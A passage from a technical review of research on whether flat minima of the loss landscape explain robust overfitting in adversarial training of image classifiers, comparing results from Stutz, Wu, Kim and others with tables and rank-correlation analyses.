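In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that this threshold also matters for neural networks. They used ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples. The largest Hessian eigenvalue usually rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above it, while the training loss fluctuated but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

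In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. Sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold. A similar effect could explain why the adversarial loss sharpens after a learning-rate cut, whether or not sharpness affects generalization, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Their formula for gradient descent with momentum can be applied to the run by Stutz and colleagues. That run used a momentum of 0.9, which gives a stability threshold of $3.8/\eta$. The threshold was 76 at the initial learning rate, and the three cuts to the rate raised it to 760, 7,600 and 76,000. The network's final eigenvalue was 1,990, so full-batch gradient descent would have been unstable there at either of the two highest learning rates. The comparison is only approximate, because the run used small batches and the eigenvalue describes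 the clean loss.

Stutz and colleagues also trained a network without any cuts, which gives a more direct comparison.

| Measurement | Rate cut three times | Constant rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Worst-case flatness | 6.48 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial loss on test images | 3.91 | 1.92 |
| Robust error on training images | 10.7% | 37.8% |
| Robust error on test images | 62.8% | 62.9% |
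| Robust error on test images with early stopping | 54.6% | 58.9% |

Without the learning-rate cuts, the network ended in a much flatter region, and its robust generalization gap was 25 points instead of 52. Its final robust error was the same, because it had also learned less from the training images. In this pair of runs, flatness was associated with a smaller gap and a lower test loss but not with higher robust accuracy. In the constant-rate run, robust error still rose by 4 points after the best checkpoint, so learning-rate cuts do not explain all of robust overfitting.

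### Full-batch adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) asked whether adversarial training also reaches the edge of stability. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They used full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, holding the current adversarial examples fixed.

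In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around $2/\eta$ in all but one setting, as Cohen and colleagues had found. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then trended downward as it oscillated. The adversarial loss fell almost steadily while sharpness was rising, then fluctuated but still fell overall once sharpness began to oscillate. The pattern also appeared with stronger PGD attacks, attacks limited by L2 distance, SVHN images and smaller training sets.

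Adversarial examples change at every step, so the loss surface changes too. To test whether this alone lowers sharpness, Feng and Paudice trained a convolutional network on images with small random perturbations that changed at every step. Sharpness then behaved as in ordinary training. The fall in sharpness during adversarial training therefore seems to depend on perturbations chosen to raise the loss.

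#### A model with two variables

Feng and Paudice explain how an attack could have this effect with a model that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$. It predicts $y(x+z)$ for an input $z$, and its single training example has input 0 and target 0. The loss is the Huber loss $\ell(s)$, which equals $s^2/2$ when $|s|\le1$ and $|s|-\tfrac12$ otherwise. An attacker may shift the input by up to $c$, so adversarial training minimizes

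$$\max_{|\delta|\le c}\ell\big((x+\delta)y\big)=\ell\big((|x|+c)\,|y|\big).$$

Without an attack, $c=0$ and the loss is zero whenever $x$ or $y$ is zero. From the starting points that Feng and Paudice consider, training ends at a point $(0,y)$, where the sharpness is $y^2$. Near such a point, each step multiplies $x$ by about $1-\eta y^2$, so $x$ can settle at zero only if $y^2$ is at most $2/\eta$. The final sharpness is just below this threshold.

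With an attack, $(0,y)$ no longer has zero loss unless $y$ is also zero, because the attacker can shift the input and $y$ multiplies the shift. The only minima left are the points $(x,0)$, where the sharpness is

$$(|x|+c)^2.$$

This could still be large if $x$ were large, but Feng and Paudice prove that for small enough step sizes $|x|$ ends up at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. Near the end of training, each step also multiplies $y$ by $1-\eta(|x|+c)^2$, which drives it to zero. The limiting sharpness is therefore of order $\eta+c^2$. For example, if $\eta=0.01$, $c=0.1$ and $x$ ends at 0.1, the sharpness is 0.04, compared with nearly 200 without an attack.

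The proof assumes that training never lands on a kink in the loss. A more important limitation is that the final model has $y=0$, so it predicts 0 for every input. This solves the problem perfectly, but a classifier has to respond to its input. The model also has no test data, so it can show how an attack removes sharp minima but not whether removing them helps robust generalization.

### Why the findings need not conflict

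The falling trend seems to contradict the rise that Wu, Stutz and their colleagues observed, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

The clearest difference between the studies is the learning rate. Feng and Paudice kept it constant, whereas the main runs in the earlier studies lowered it. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network at a constant rate, and it ended in a fairly flat region. This fits Feng and Paudice's result, but the final sharpness alone does not show whether sharpness had been falling.

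Batch size also affects the eigenvalue. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that in ordinary mini-batch training, batch sharpness settles at $2/\eta$, while the eigenvalue of the full training loss is generally lower. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The difference can be small. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the eigenvalue settled at about 200 with batches of 100 examples and about 208 with full batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that full-batch sharpness alone can mislead in mini-batch training, because every step uses a different loss surface. None of these results shows how small batches affect sharpness under attack.

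Squared error pulls the outputs towards fixed targets, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the right class. Greater confidence makes the loss look sharper on misclassified images but flatter on correctly classified ones. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop at the end of ordinary cross-entropy training because of the flattening on correctly classified images. Cross-entropy alone therefore does not explain why Wu and colleagues saw the loss on training images sharpen.

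Holding the adversarial examples fixed can hide some of the sharpness, because the loss on reused examples underestimates the adversarial loss at changed weights. The eigenvalue that Feng and Paudice measured could therefore fall while the sharpness of the recomputed adversarial loss stayed the same or rose. That eigenvalue also describes only the effect of tiny weight changes, unlike average-case flatness.

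Finally, Feng and Paudice did not test for robust overfitting. They chose attack limits of 2/255 to 4/255 to study training dynamics, not to maximize robust accuracy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found robust overfitting less pronounced at 2/255 than at larger limits on CIFAR-10. Sharpness may therefore have fallen in networks that were hardly overfitting, which would not contradict a link between sharpness and robust overfitting.

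### What a single run cannot show

Many things change along with flatness during a training run. After the best epoch, the training loss keeps falling, the network usually becomes more confident, the size of its weights may change, and the learning rate is often lower. Anything that rises steadily after that point, including the epoch number, will correlate with test loss.

Some of these changes affect measured sharpness directly:

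- **Training loss.** Suppose a weight change damages a network so badly that it gives all ten classes equal probability. Its loss becomes 2.3. If the loss was 1.0 before, the rise is 1.3, but if it was 0.17, the rise is 2.13. The better-fitted network looks sharper although both end in the same state.
- **Confidence.** Growing confidence can make the loss look sharper even on correctly classified training images, if the weight changes are large enough to reverse predictions. In a two-class problem with logistic loss, a change that turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$ raises the loss by exactly $m$, so the rise is larger for a more confident network.
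- **Weight norm.** A change in the size of the weights can alter the Hessian eigenvalue even when the network's outputs stay the same, though average-case and worst-case flatness avoid this problem.

Stutz and colleagues saved the network every five epochs, which gives 30 checkpoints. Each checkpoint developed from the one before, so together they provide less evidence about the link between flatness and generalization than 30 independent tests would.

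The order of events might help separate cause from effect, since a cause has to come first. Wu and colleagues write that the landscape becomes sharper immediately after the gap increases. Taken literally, this would make sharpening an unlikely cause of the gap, but their plots are 20 epochs apart, which is too far to settle the order. Other researchers trace robust overfitting to noisy labels or to changes in the features the network learns for each class. Such changes could widen the gap and sharpen the loss at the same time, even if neither affected the other.

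## Comparisons across training methods

A single training run cannot isolate the effect of flatness, so another approach is to compare networks trained with different methods. If flatness matters, methods whose robustness carries over better to new images should end in flatter regions. They generally do at the last epoch, but the pattern largely disappears when the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint.

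### Five methods compared by eye

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with four improvements on it, using a PreAct ResNet-18 and the same settings as in their single-run experiment.

- TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the predicted probabilities.
- MART trains on attacked images and adds a similar penalty, which counts for more on images that the network tends to get wrong.
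- RST adds images without labels. An ordinary network guesses their labels, and TRADES then trains on all the images together.
- Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training.

For one image, the TRADES loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x')\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. MART multiplies its own KL penalty by $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right class on the clean image.

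All four alternatives had a smaller robust generalization gap than standard training and a flatter loss along a random direction in weight space. Across all five methods, the smaller the gap, the flatter the loss. If gap and flatness were unrelated, the chance of the two rankings matching exactly would be 1 in 120.

Early stopping had the flattest loss curve and the smallest gap between robust training and test accuracy, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to early stopping's low robust training accuracy. They conclude that a flatter loss landscape directly narrows the gap, but raises robust test accuracy only if robust training accuracy is also high.

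The comparison has no numerical measure of flatness, and one of its five networks is an earlier checkpoint of another. The plots also show cross-entropy on attacked images, but TRADES and MART minimize different losses. A network trained with either method is not necessarily at a minimum of the plotted curve, so the plot may partly reflect the choice of training loss.

### Flatness and adversarial loss in 74 runs

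Stutz and colleagues put numbers on this comparison and extended it to many more methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one part of the training at a time. Some changes affected the loss or the labels:

- TRADES and MART;
- self-supervision, which also makes the network predict how far an image has been rotated;
- label smoothing;
- label noise, which gives some training images random labels.

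Others affected the data, through extra unlabelled images or the strong image distortions of AutoAugment. A third group acted on the weights:

- adversarial weight perturbation (AWP);
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range;
- weight averaging;
- Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that favours wide valleys.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele also varied the learning rate, the batch size, the strength of the training attack and the activation function. Their *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* lists 74 runs in all.

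Flatness, robust error and adversarial loss were measured on the first 1,000 test images, using the network from the last epoch. The error comes from AutoAttack. The loss comes from 20 steps of PGD with ten restarts, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as the network gets it wrong and so does not find the highest loss.

Across the runs, the measure of average-case flatness, which is lower for flatter networks, had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with adversarial test loss. Networks with a lower adversarial test loss therefore tended to be flatter. The relationship remained visible when Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the size of the random weight changes. Flatness of the loss on clean images had a correlation of only 0.27 with adversarial test loss, so it matters that flatness is measured on adversarial examples.

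Worst-case flatness correlated less strongly with test loss, at 0.54. Stutz and colleagues contrast this with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the worst case is what matters, but add that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the neighbourhood size and so less comparable between methods. The neighbourhood size they used is uncertain. The main paper gives 0.00075 for its comparison of methods, but the supplement gives 0.003 for the values in its tables. The plots support 0.003, because all their values at the smaller size are below about 0.4, while the tables give 6.5 for the baseline.

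A strong correlation between flatness and test loss is less impressive than it looks, because test loss enters both measures. With $\rho$ computed on test images, the correlation is between

$$\rho(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\nu[\rho(w+\nu)]-\rho(w).$$

The subtraction alone would lower the correlation, since a higher $\rho(w)$ reduces the second quantity. But confident mistakes increase both quantities, which raises the correlation. Using the same images for both measurements does not fully explain the correlation, since flatness measured on training images also correlated with test loss, though less strongly.

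### Why they plot loss instead of error

Stutz and colleagues mainly plot adversarial loss, although users care about robust accuracy. They do so because the relationship between loss and robust error bends at a loss of about 2.3, the value when a model assigns equal probability to each of ten classes.

In their results, robust error rises much faster with test loss below the bend than above it. Below the bend, the network trained with extra unlabelled images has a test loss of 1.18 and a robust error of 48.9%, and the TRADES network has 1.74 and 56.7%. A difference of 0.56 in loss therefore goes with almost 8 percentage points of error. Above the bend, MART has a loss of 2.58 and an error of 61.0%, and the baseline has 3.91 and 62.8%, so a difference of 1.33 in loss goes with less than 2 points of error.

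Above the bend, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less confident in its wrong answers. For example, raising the probability of the right class from 0.1% to 5% lowers the loss on an image from 6.9 to 3.0, but the network still misclassifies the image.

Plotting loss therefore gives a straighter line, but it also gives weight to improvements that do not make the network more robust. For the 73 runs with usable values, the Pearson correlation of average-case flatness is about 0.66 with robust error, compared with the published 0.85 with loss. (This is a separate calculation from the supplement's tables. It leaves out one weight-clipping run whose flatness appears as exactly 0, presumably by mistake.)

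### The same methods with early stopping

The main paper lists 19 methods, with each network's robust error at the last epoch and at the checkpoint early stopping would choose. The table below sorts the methods from flattest to sharpest. All errors are percentages measured with AutoAttack, and flatness and training error are for the last epoch.

| Method | Average-case flatness | Training error | Test error, last epoch | Test error, early stopping |
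|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 30.0 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Self-supervision | 0.33 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
| Cyclic learning rate | 0.35 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Weight clipping | 0.41 | 39.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Strong weight decay | 0.50 | 32.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
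| TRADES | 0.57 | 15.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 8.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| MART | 0.73 | 20.8 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
| Late learning-rate cuts | 0.80 | 18.4 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
| Baseline | 1.21 | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Training attack of 9/255 | 1.33 | 11.1 | 60.9 | 53.8 |
| GeLU activation | 1.55 | 3.2 | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| MiSH activation | 1.56 | 5.3 | 59.8 | 53.7 |
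| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 5.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 |

The paper does not report rank correlations for these columns, so those in the next table were calculated for this report. The table gives the rank correlation of average-case flatness with six outcomes for the 19 methods. Tied values share their average rank, and the two rows on loss use figures from the supplement.

| Outcome | Rank correlation with average-case flatness |
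|---|---|
| Robust generalization gap, last epoch | 0.87 |
| Adversarial test loss, last epoch | 0.85 |
| Rise in robust test error since the best checkpoint | 0.76 |
| Robust test error, last epoch | 0.72 |
| Adversarial test loss, early stopping | 0.21 |
| Robust test error, early stopping | −0.09 |

At the last epoch, flatter networks have a much smaller gap and usually a lower robust error. But a method's flatness at the last epoch barely predicts the robust error it reaches with early stopping. The paper's group averages also show this, since the methods with good, average and poor final robustness have mean flatness values of 0.40, 0.69 and 1.21, but mean early-stopped errors of 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%.

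This suggests that average-case flatness mainly tracks how far a run has overfitted. The baseline, for example, loses 8.2 points of robustness after its best checkpoint, while AWP loses 0.7. AWP is far flatter at the end of training, but with early stopping the two differ in robustness by only one point.

Robust training error supports this reading. Its rank correlation with flatness is −0.87, so flatter networks tend to fit their training images less closely. Training error also ranks the methods by final test error about as well as flatness does, with correlations of −0.74 and 0.72 respectively. After controlling for training error, the rank correlation between flatness and final test error falls to 0.22, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 19 methods.

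The −0.09 for early stopping relates flatness at the last checkpoint to error at an earlier one, so it does not show whether flatness at the best checkpoint is associated with robustness at that checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues plot the flatness of early-stopped networks but do not tabulate it.

Noise also matters more for the early-stopped errors because they are closer together. Their standard deviation across methods is 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 at the last epoch. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error of a single robust error near 55% is about 1.6 points, although some of it cancels because every method is tested on the same images. Noise could therefore hide a weak link, but probably not one as strong as the link at the last epoch.

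The result also depends somewhat on the choice of 19 methods. Over the 73 usable runs, the Pearson correlation between flatness and error is 0.33 with early stopping, half the 0.66 at the last epoch. Without the 12 runs that end less robust than the baseline, such as those with no weight decay or a very low learning rate, the correlation falls to −0.02 with early stopping but only to 0.61 at the last epoch. Flatness can therefore help identify badly tuned training, but it does not distinguish the better methods from one another when they are stopped early.

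### Changing one setting at a time

Methods such as AutoAugment and TRADES differ in many ways besides flatness. Comparing one method at different strengths removes some of these differences. Stutz and colleagues made this comparison for many of the methods they studied and found that settings with a lower adversarial loss were usually flatter.

The full results again look different with early stopping. Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered average-case flatness from 1.30 to 0.51 and the final robust error from 61.0% to 58.1%, but the early-stopped error stayed between 54.3% and 55.3%, with no trend. Raising the share of random labels from 10% to 40% lowered flatness from 0.69 to 0.21 and the final error from 60.8% to 55.0%. The early-stopped error barely differed between the two ends of that range, at 55.0% for one and 54.8% for the other.

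TRADES is an exception, in that its flatter networks had lower error at both the final and early-stopped checkpoints. As the weight of its penalty rose from 1 to 9, the flatness measure fell from 0.78 to 0.45 (lower is flatter), the final error from 61.9% to 55.0%, and the early-stopped error from 59.6% to 53.0%. However, the penalty directly trains the network to keep its predictions stable under attack, so it could improve robustness and flatness separately.

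Changing even one setting can therefore affect the results through several mechanisms. Kim and colleagues varied such choices systematically in their 1,344 models, which allows a more careful comparison.

### Methods that break the pattern

Entropy-SGD has the flattest adversarial loss of the 19 methods, with a value of 0.28. Before each weight update, it takes noisy steps around the current weights to estimate how wide the surrounding low-loss region is, then moves towards wide regions. Its final error is 4.2 points below the baseline's. With early stopping, however, its error is higher than the baseline's, at 56.9% against 54.6%. The best of four Entropy-SGD settings had an error of 55.2%, still slightly worse than the baseline.

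Entropy-SGD still misclassifies 46.1% of attacked training images when training ends, so it avoids most of the overfitting partly by not learning the training set very well. It therefore does not meet Wu and colleagues' condition of high training robustness.

Weight averaging breaks the pattern in the other direction. It keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\bar w^{(t)}=\tau\,\bar w^{(t-1)}+(1-\tau)\,w^{(t)},$$

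in the hope of landing near the middle of a valley. At the last epoch it is no flatter than the baseline, at 1.28 against 1.21, but its early-stopped error of 53.0% is the second lowest in the table. This case is weaker evidence than Entropy-SGD. With three other values of $\tau$, the early-stopped error was 54.2%, 56.3% and 58.0%, so the 53.0% may owe something to luck.

Other methods look flat by one measure and sharp by the other. The three smooth activation functions (GeLU, MiSH and SiLU) have the highest average-case values in the table, from 1.55 to 1.71, but lower worst-case values than the baseline (3.5 to 4.2, compared with 6.5). Tighter weight clipping made the network more robust and lowered its worst-case value from 7.4 to 4.6, but raised its average-case value from 0.26 to 0.41.

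Stutz and colleagues conclude that a successful method needs at least some flatness, whether average-case or worst-case. This claim is much weaker than a correlation with either measure, and it is harder to refute because a robust network only has to be flat on one of them. A run with batches of only eight images still seems to contradict it. That run was sharper than the baseline on both measures, with an average-case value of 1.55 and a worst-case value of 12.3, yet its final robust error was lower, at 58.2% against 62.8%.

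### Published early-stopped models

Stutz and colleagues also tested eight published networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The networks' developers had used early stopping, so for these networks flatness and robustness were measured on the same checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues report that these networks are consistently more robust and flatter than the ones they trained themselves, which confirms the general trend.

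That is true compared with the paper's baseline, but not compared with all its networks. The published models have average-case values from 0.08 to 0.70, and more than half of the 19 methods above have values in that range. The published model with the highest robust error, 57.6%, is less robust than eight of the 19 methods are at the last epoch.

Among the eight published models, the trend runs the other way:

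| Published model | Average-case flatness | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0.08 | 45.8% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 0.23 | 49.2% |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.30 | 57.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.49 | 43.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, stopping attacks early | 0.51 | 47.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.61 | 42.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES | 0.61 | 46.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 0.70 | 40.8% |

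The least flat network, by Carmon and colleagues, is the most robust. The rank correlation between the flatness measure, which is lower for flatter networks, and robust error is −0.59, so flatter networks tend to have higher error. Eight models are too few to establish that flatter networks are less robust, and the models differ in architecture, training method and data (Carmon and colleagues, for instance, used extra unlabelled images). But these results do not support the idea that the flatter of two well-trained networks is likely to be more robust.

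The network by Pang and colleagues also shows how confidence affects the measure. It classifies 85% of clean test images correctly, but its average loss on them is 1.84, not far below the 2.3 it would get by giving every class equal probability. Its probabilities must therefore be spread widely over the classes, which keeps the loss from rising much when the weights change. This may explain why it scores only 0.08 on the measure, a very low value. Removing this network strengthens the reversed correlation to −0.83.

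### Training on several machines

The more recent *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares ways of sharing training among several agents, rather than changes to the loss or the data. In centralized training, the agents average their gradients and update one shared model. In decentralized training, each agent keeps its own copy and repeatedly mixes its weights with those of its neighbours, using one of two methods. In diffusion, an agent updates its weights and then mixes them. In consensus, it mixes first and then applies a gradient computed at the weights it had before mixing.

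Their theory asks how quickly each method leaves a local minimum $w^*$ of the adversarial loss $J$. For $K$ agents with weights $w_{k,n}$ after $n$ steps, they measure this by the average height above the minimum:

$$\mathrm{ER}_n=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,J(w_{k,n})-J(w^*).$$

A method that escapes sharp minima faster should tend to end in flatter ones. Differences between the agents' data and between their copies of the model help decentralized methods escape faster, provided that batches are large and the attack is weak. The derivation treats the curvature near the minimum as fixed and assumes that each image has a single worst attack.

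Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet agreed with the theory for weak attacks. The decentralized models had flatter loss plots than the centralized ones, and consensus gave slightly flatter models than diffusion. With stronger attacks, some decentralized models were sharper than their centralized counterparts. With large batches, they nevertheless had higher accuracy both under AutoAttack and on clean images.

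Cao and colleagues conclude that flatness is important but "not the sole determinant" of robustness. They found that centralized training with large batches and strong attacks did worse at minimizing the training loss, which helps explain why its flatter models were less robust. The flatter network trained with Entropy-SGD had also learned less from its training data.

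## Correlations across more than 1,300 trained models

Most of the 74 runs by Stutz and colleagues change one setting of a single baseline, so they cannot show how far the link between flatness and robustness depends on the other settings. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10, using every combination of eight common training choices, and tested how well 17 measures predict the robust generalization gap. Most measures of flatness predicted it poorly. Models with greater average-case flatness even tended to have larger gaps.

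### The models and the measures

| Training choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10 |
| Training method | ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Weight perturbation | none, AWP |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | none, random crops and flips |
| Extra data | none, additional images collected by Carmon and colleagues |
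| Early stopping | no, yes |

Ordinary training uses no attack, so the number of attack steps does not apply to it. The remaining options give 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 models. The three adversarial methods give 1,152 models, and half of these, 576, were trained on one-step attacks.

Training with one-step attacks takes much less computation than training with ten-step ones, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack and loses almost all its robustness to stronger ones. Such a network has a very small robust generalization gap under PGD-10 because it fails on both training and test images.

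Every run lasted 200 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. The published code saves both the best and the last checkpoint of each run, so the 1,344 models probably come from 672 runs.

The 17 measures cover the size of the weights, the margins of the predictions, the smoothness of the outputs as the image changes, flatness in weight space, and the length of the loss gradient. Kim and colleagues computed all of them on training images and recomputed eight on PGD-10 examples.

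### Kendall's rank correlation

To compare a measure with the gap, Kim and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the model with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose four models have sharpness values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 10, 30, 20 and 40 points. Of the six pairs, only the pair with the second and third models disagrees, so $\tau=(5-1)/6=0.67$. If there are no ties, the share of agreeing pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$. A correlation of −0.36 therefore means 32% of pairs agree and 68% disagree.

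For every flatness measure in the study, a higher value means a sharper loss. The flatness hypothesis therefore predicts a positive $\tau$ with the gap and a negative $\tau$ with robust test accuracy.

A single $\tau$ over all 1,344 models mixes the effects of eight choices. Two summaries try to separate them, and batch size shows how each works:

- $\psi$ varies one choice. It divides the models into groups that differ only in batch size, such as a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and the same other settings at all four sizes. It computes $\tau$ within each group and averages the results.
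- $\pi$ holds one choice fixed. It computes $\tau$ among all the models with a batch size of 32, does the same for 64, 128 and 256, and averages the four results.

Jiang and colleagues introduced $\psi$ in their study of ordinary training. Kim and colleagues added $\pi$ because $\tau$ varied so much between the small groups used to compute $\psi$. For example, average-case flatness has a $\psi$ of −0.22 for batch size, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

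Some of this spread is unavoidable. When a choice has only two options and each group contains two models, $\tau$ can only be 1 or −1. When the number of attack steps varies, average-case flatness has a $\psi$ of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Both values follow from 79% of pairs disagreeing and 21% agreeing, so the large standard deviation adds no information in this case.

### Simpson's paradox

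In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example with two training methods and three batch sizes shows how this can happen.

| | Small batch | Medium batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | sharpness 1, gap 40 | sharpness 2, gap 45 | sharpness 3, gap 50 |
| Method B | sharpness 4, gap 5 | sharpness 5, gap 10 | sharpness 6, gap 15 |

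Within each method, sharper models have larger gaps, so $\tau$ is 1. But method B's models are sharper than method A's and have much smaller gaps. Among all six models, 6 pairs agree and 9 disagree, so $\tau$ is −0.2. Someone who looked only at the combined result would conclude that sharper models have a slight tendency toward smaller gaps.

The same thing happens with real measures. One norm-based measure is the logarithm of the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). It ranges from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for WRN-28-10, mainly because the larger network has more layers and weights. Its correlation with the gap is 0.18 over all models and 0.37 when the architecture is fixed.

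Neither summary removes the paradox completely. $\pi$ fixes only one choice, so any of the other seven can still hide or reverse a trend. $\psi$ comes closer to a controlled comparison because the models in a group differ in only one choice, but changing that choice can still affect flatness and the gap separately. In the invented example, $\psi$ is correctly 1 when batch size varies and −1 when the method varies.

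### What the flatness measures predicted

The next table gives $\tau$ for the four flatness measures. Two of its columns control for how well the models fit their training data. One covers only models with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, which excludes the non-robust ones. The other gives the average of the $\tau$ values computed within training-loss bins of width 0.1.

| Flatness measure | Gap, all models | Gap, training loss at most 1.5 | Gap, similar training loss | Robust test accuracy, all models |
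|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| PAC-Bayes, clean images | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes, PGD-10 examples | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| Estimated sharpness, clean images | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Estimated sharpness, PGD-10 examples | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Scale-invariant sharpness, clean images | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
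| Scale-invariant sharpness, PGD-10 examples | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

Over all models, only the PAC-Bayes measure on PGD-10 examples correlates clearly and positively with the robust generalization gap. Most of the other measures have correlations that are near zero or negative. Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures correlate poorly with the gap and that sharper minima can even go with smaller gaps.

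They point out that this matches a study of ordinary training by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in which sharper models often did better on data unlike the training set. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) likewise found that regularized models often end in sharper minima and can be more robust.

#### Why the PAC-Bayes correlation is misleading

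The correlation of 0.59 comes mostly from the difference between robust and non-robust models, so it is weaker evidence for the flatness hypothesis than it looks. The measure depends on how much weight noise it takes to raise a network's error by ten percentage points, and an ordinarily trained network already misclassifies almost every PGD-10 example. An error of 95% can rise by only 5 points, so no amount of noise reaches the threshold. The network gets a very low value, which would normally mean a flat loss, only because it was not robust to begin with.

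In the study's plot, non-robust models have values below 5 and almost no gap, while robust models have values above 5. The measure therefore ranks a large group of models with small gaps below the rest, which produces many agreeing pairs. The same separation also produces the correlation of 0.61 with robust test accuracy. In that correlation, "sharper" models tend to be more robust, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

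Removing models with a training loss above 1.5 lowers the correlation with the gap to 0.26. Most of the remaining correlation seems to reflect overfitting within a run. Among these better-fitted models, $\psi$ is 0.65 when only early stopping varies, so a final checkpoint usually has both a higher value of the measure and a larger gap than the early-stopped one. With early stopping held fixed, $\pi$ is only 0.08. The measure can therefore be used to distinguish an overfitted checkpoint from an earlier one, as the single-run studies would suggest, but it barely separates models with the same early-stopping setting.

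### Flatter and more robust, but with a larger gap

The results for average-case flatness look contradictory. Its correlation is −0.42 with robust test accuracy and −0.36 with the gap, so flatter models tend to be more robust, as Stutz and colleagues found, but also tend to have larger gaps.

Both correlations can hold, because a model that does better than another on test images has a larger gap if its advantage on training images is even greater. Three invented networks show how they can arise together.

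| Network | Average-case flatness | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, early stopping | 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Adversarial training, last epoch | 1.2 | 90% | 45% | 45 |

The flatter network is more robust in all three pairs, so $\tau$ between sharpness and robust test accuracy is −1. But $\tau$ between sharpness and the gap is −0.33, because the ordinary network is the sharpest and has the smallest gap, so the sharper network has the smaller gap in both pairs that include it. Between the two adversarially trained networks, the flatter one has higher test accuracy and a smaller gap, as the hypothesis predicts.

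Non-robust models seem to have a similar effect in the real data. When Kim and colleagues excluded models with a high training loss, the correlation with the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15. Holding the number of attack steps fixed weakened it to −0.10, which suggests that much of the correlation came from mixing models trained with one-step and ten-step attacks.

Catastrophic overfitting would also explain an odd result for early stopping. When only early stopping varies, the flatter checkpoint is usually more robust ($\psi$ = −0.66 for robust test accuracy) but often has the larger gap ($\psi$ = −0.30). If a one-step run collapses late in training, its final checkpoint has low accuracy on both the training and test sets, and so hardly any gap.

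### How this fits the earlier positive findings

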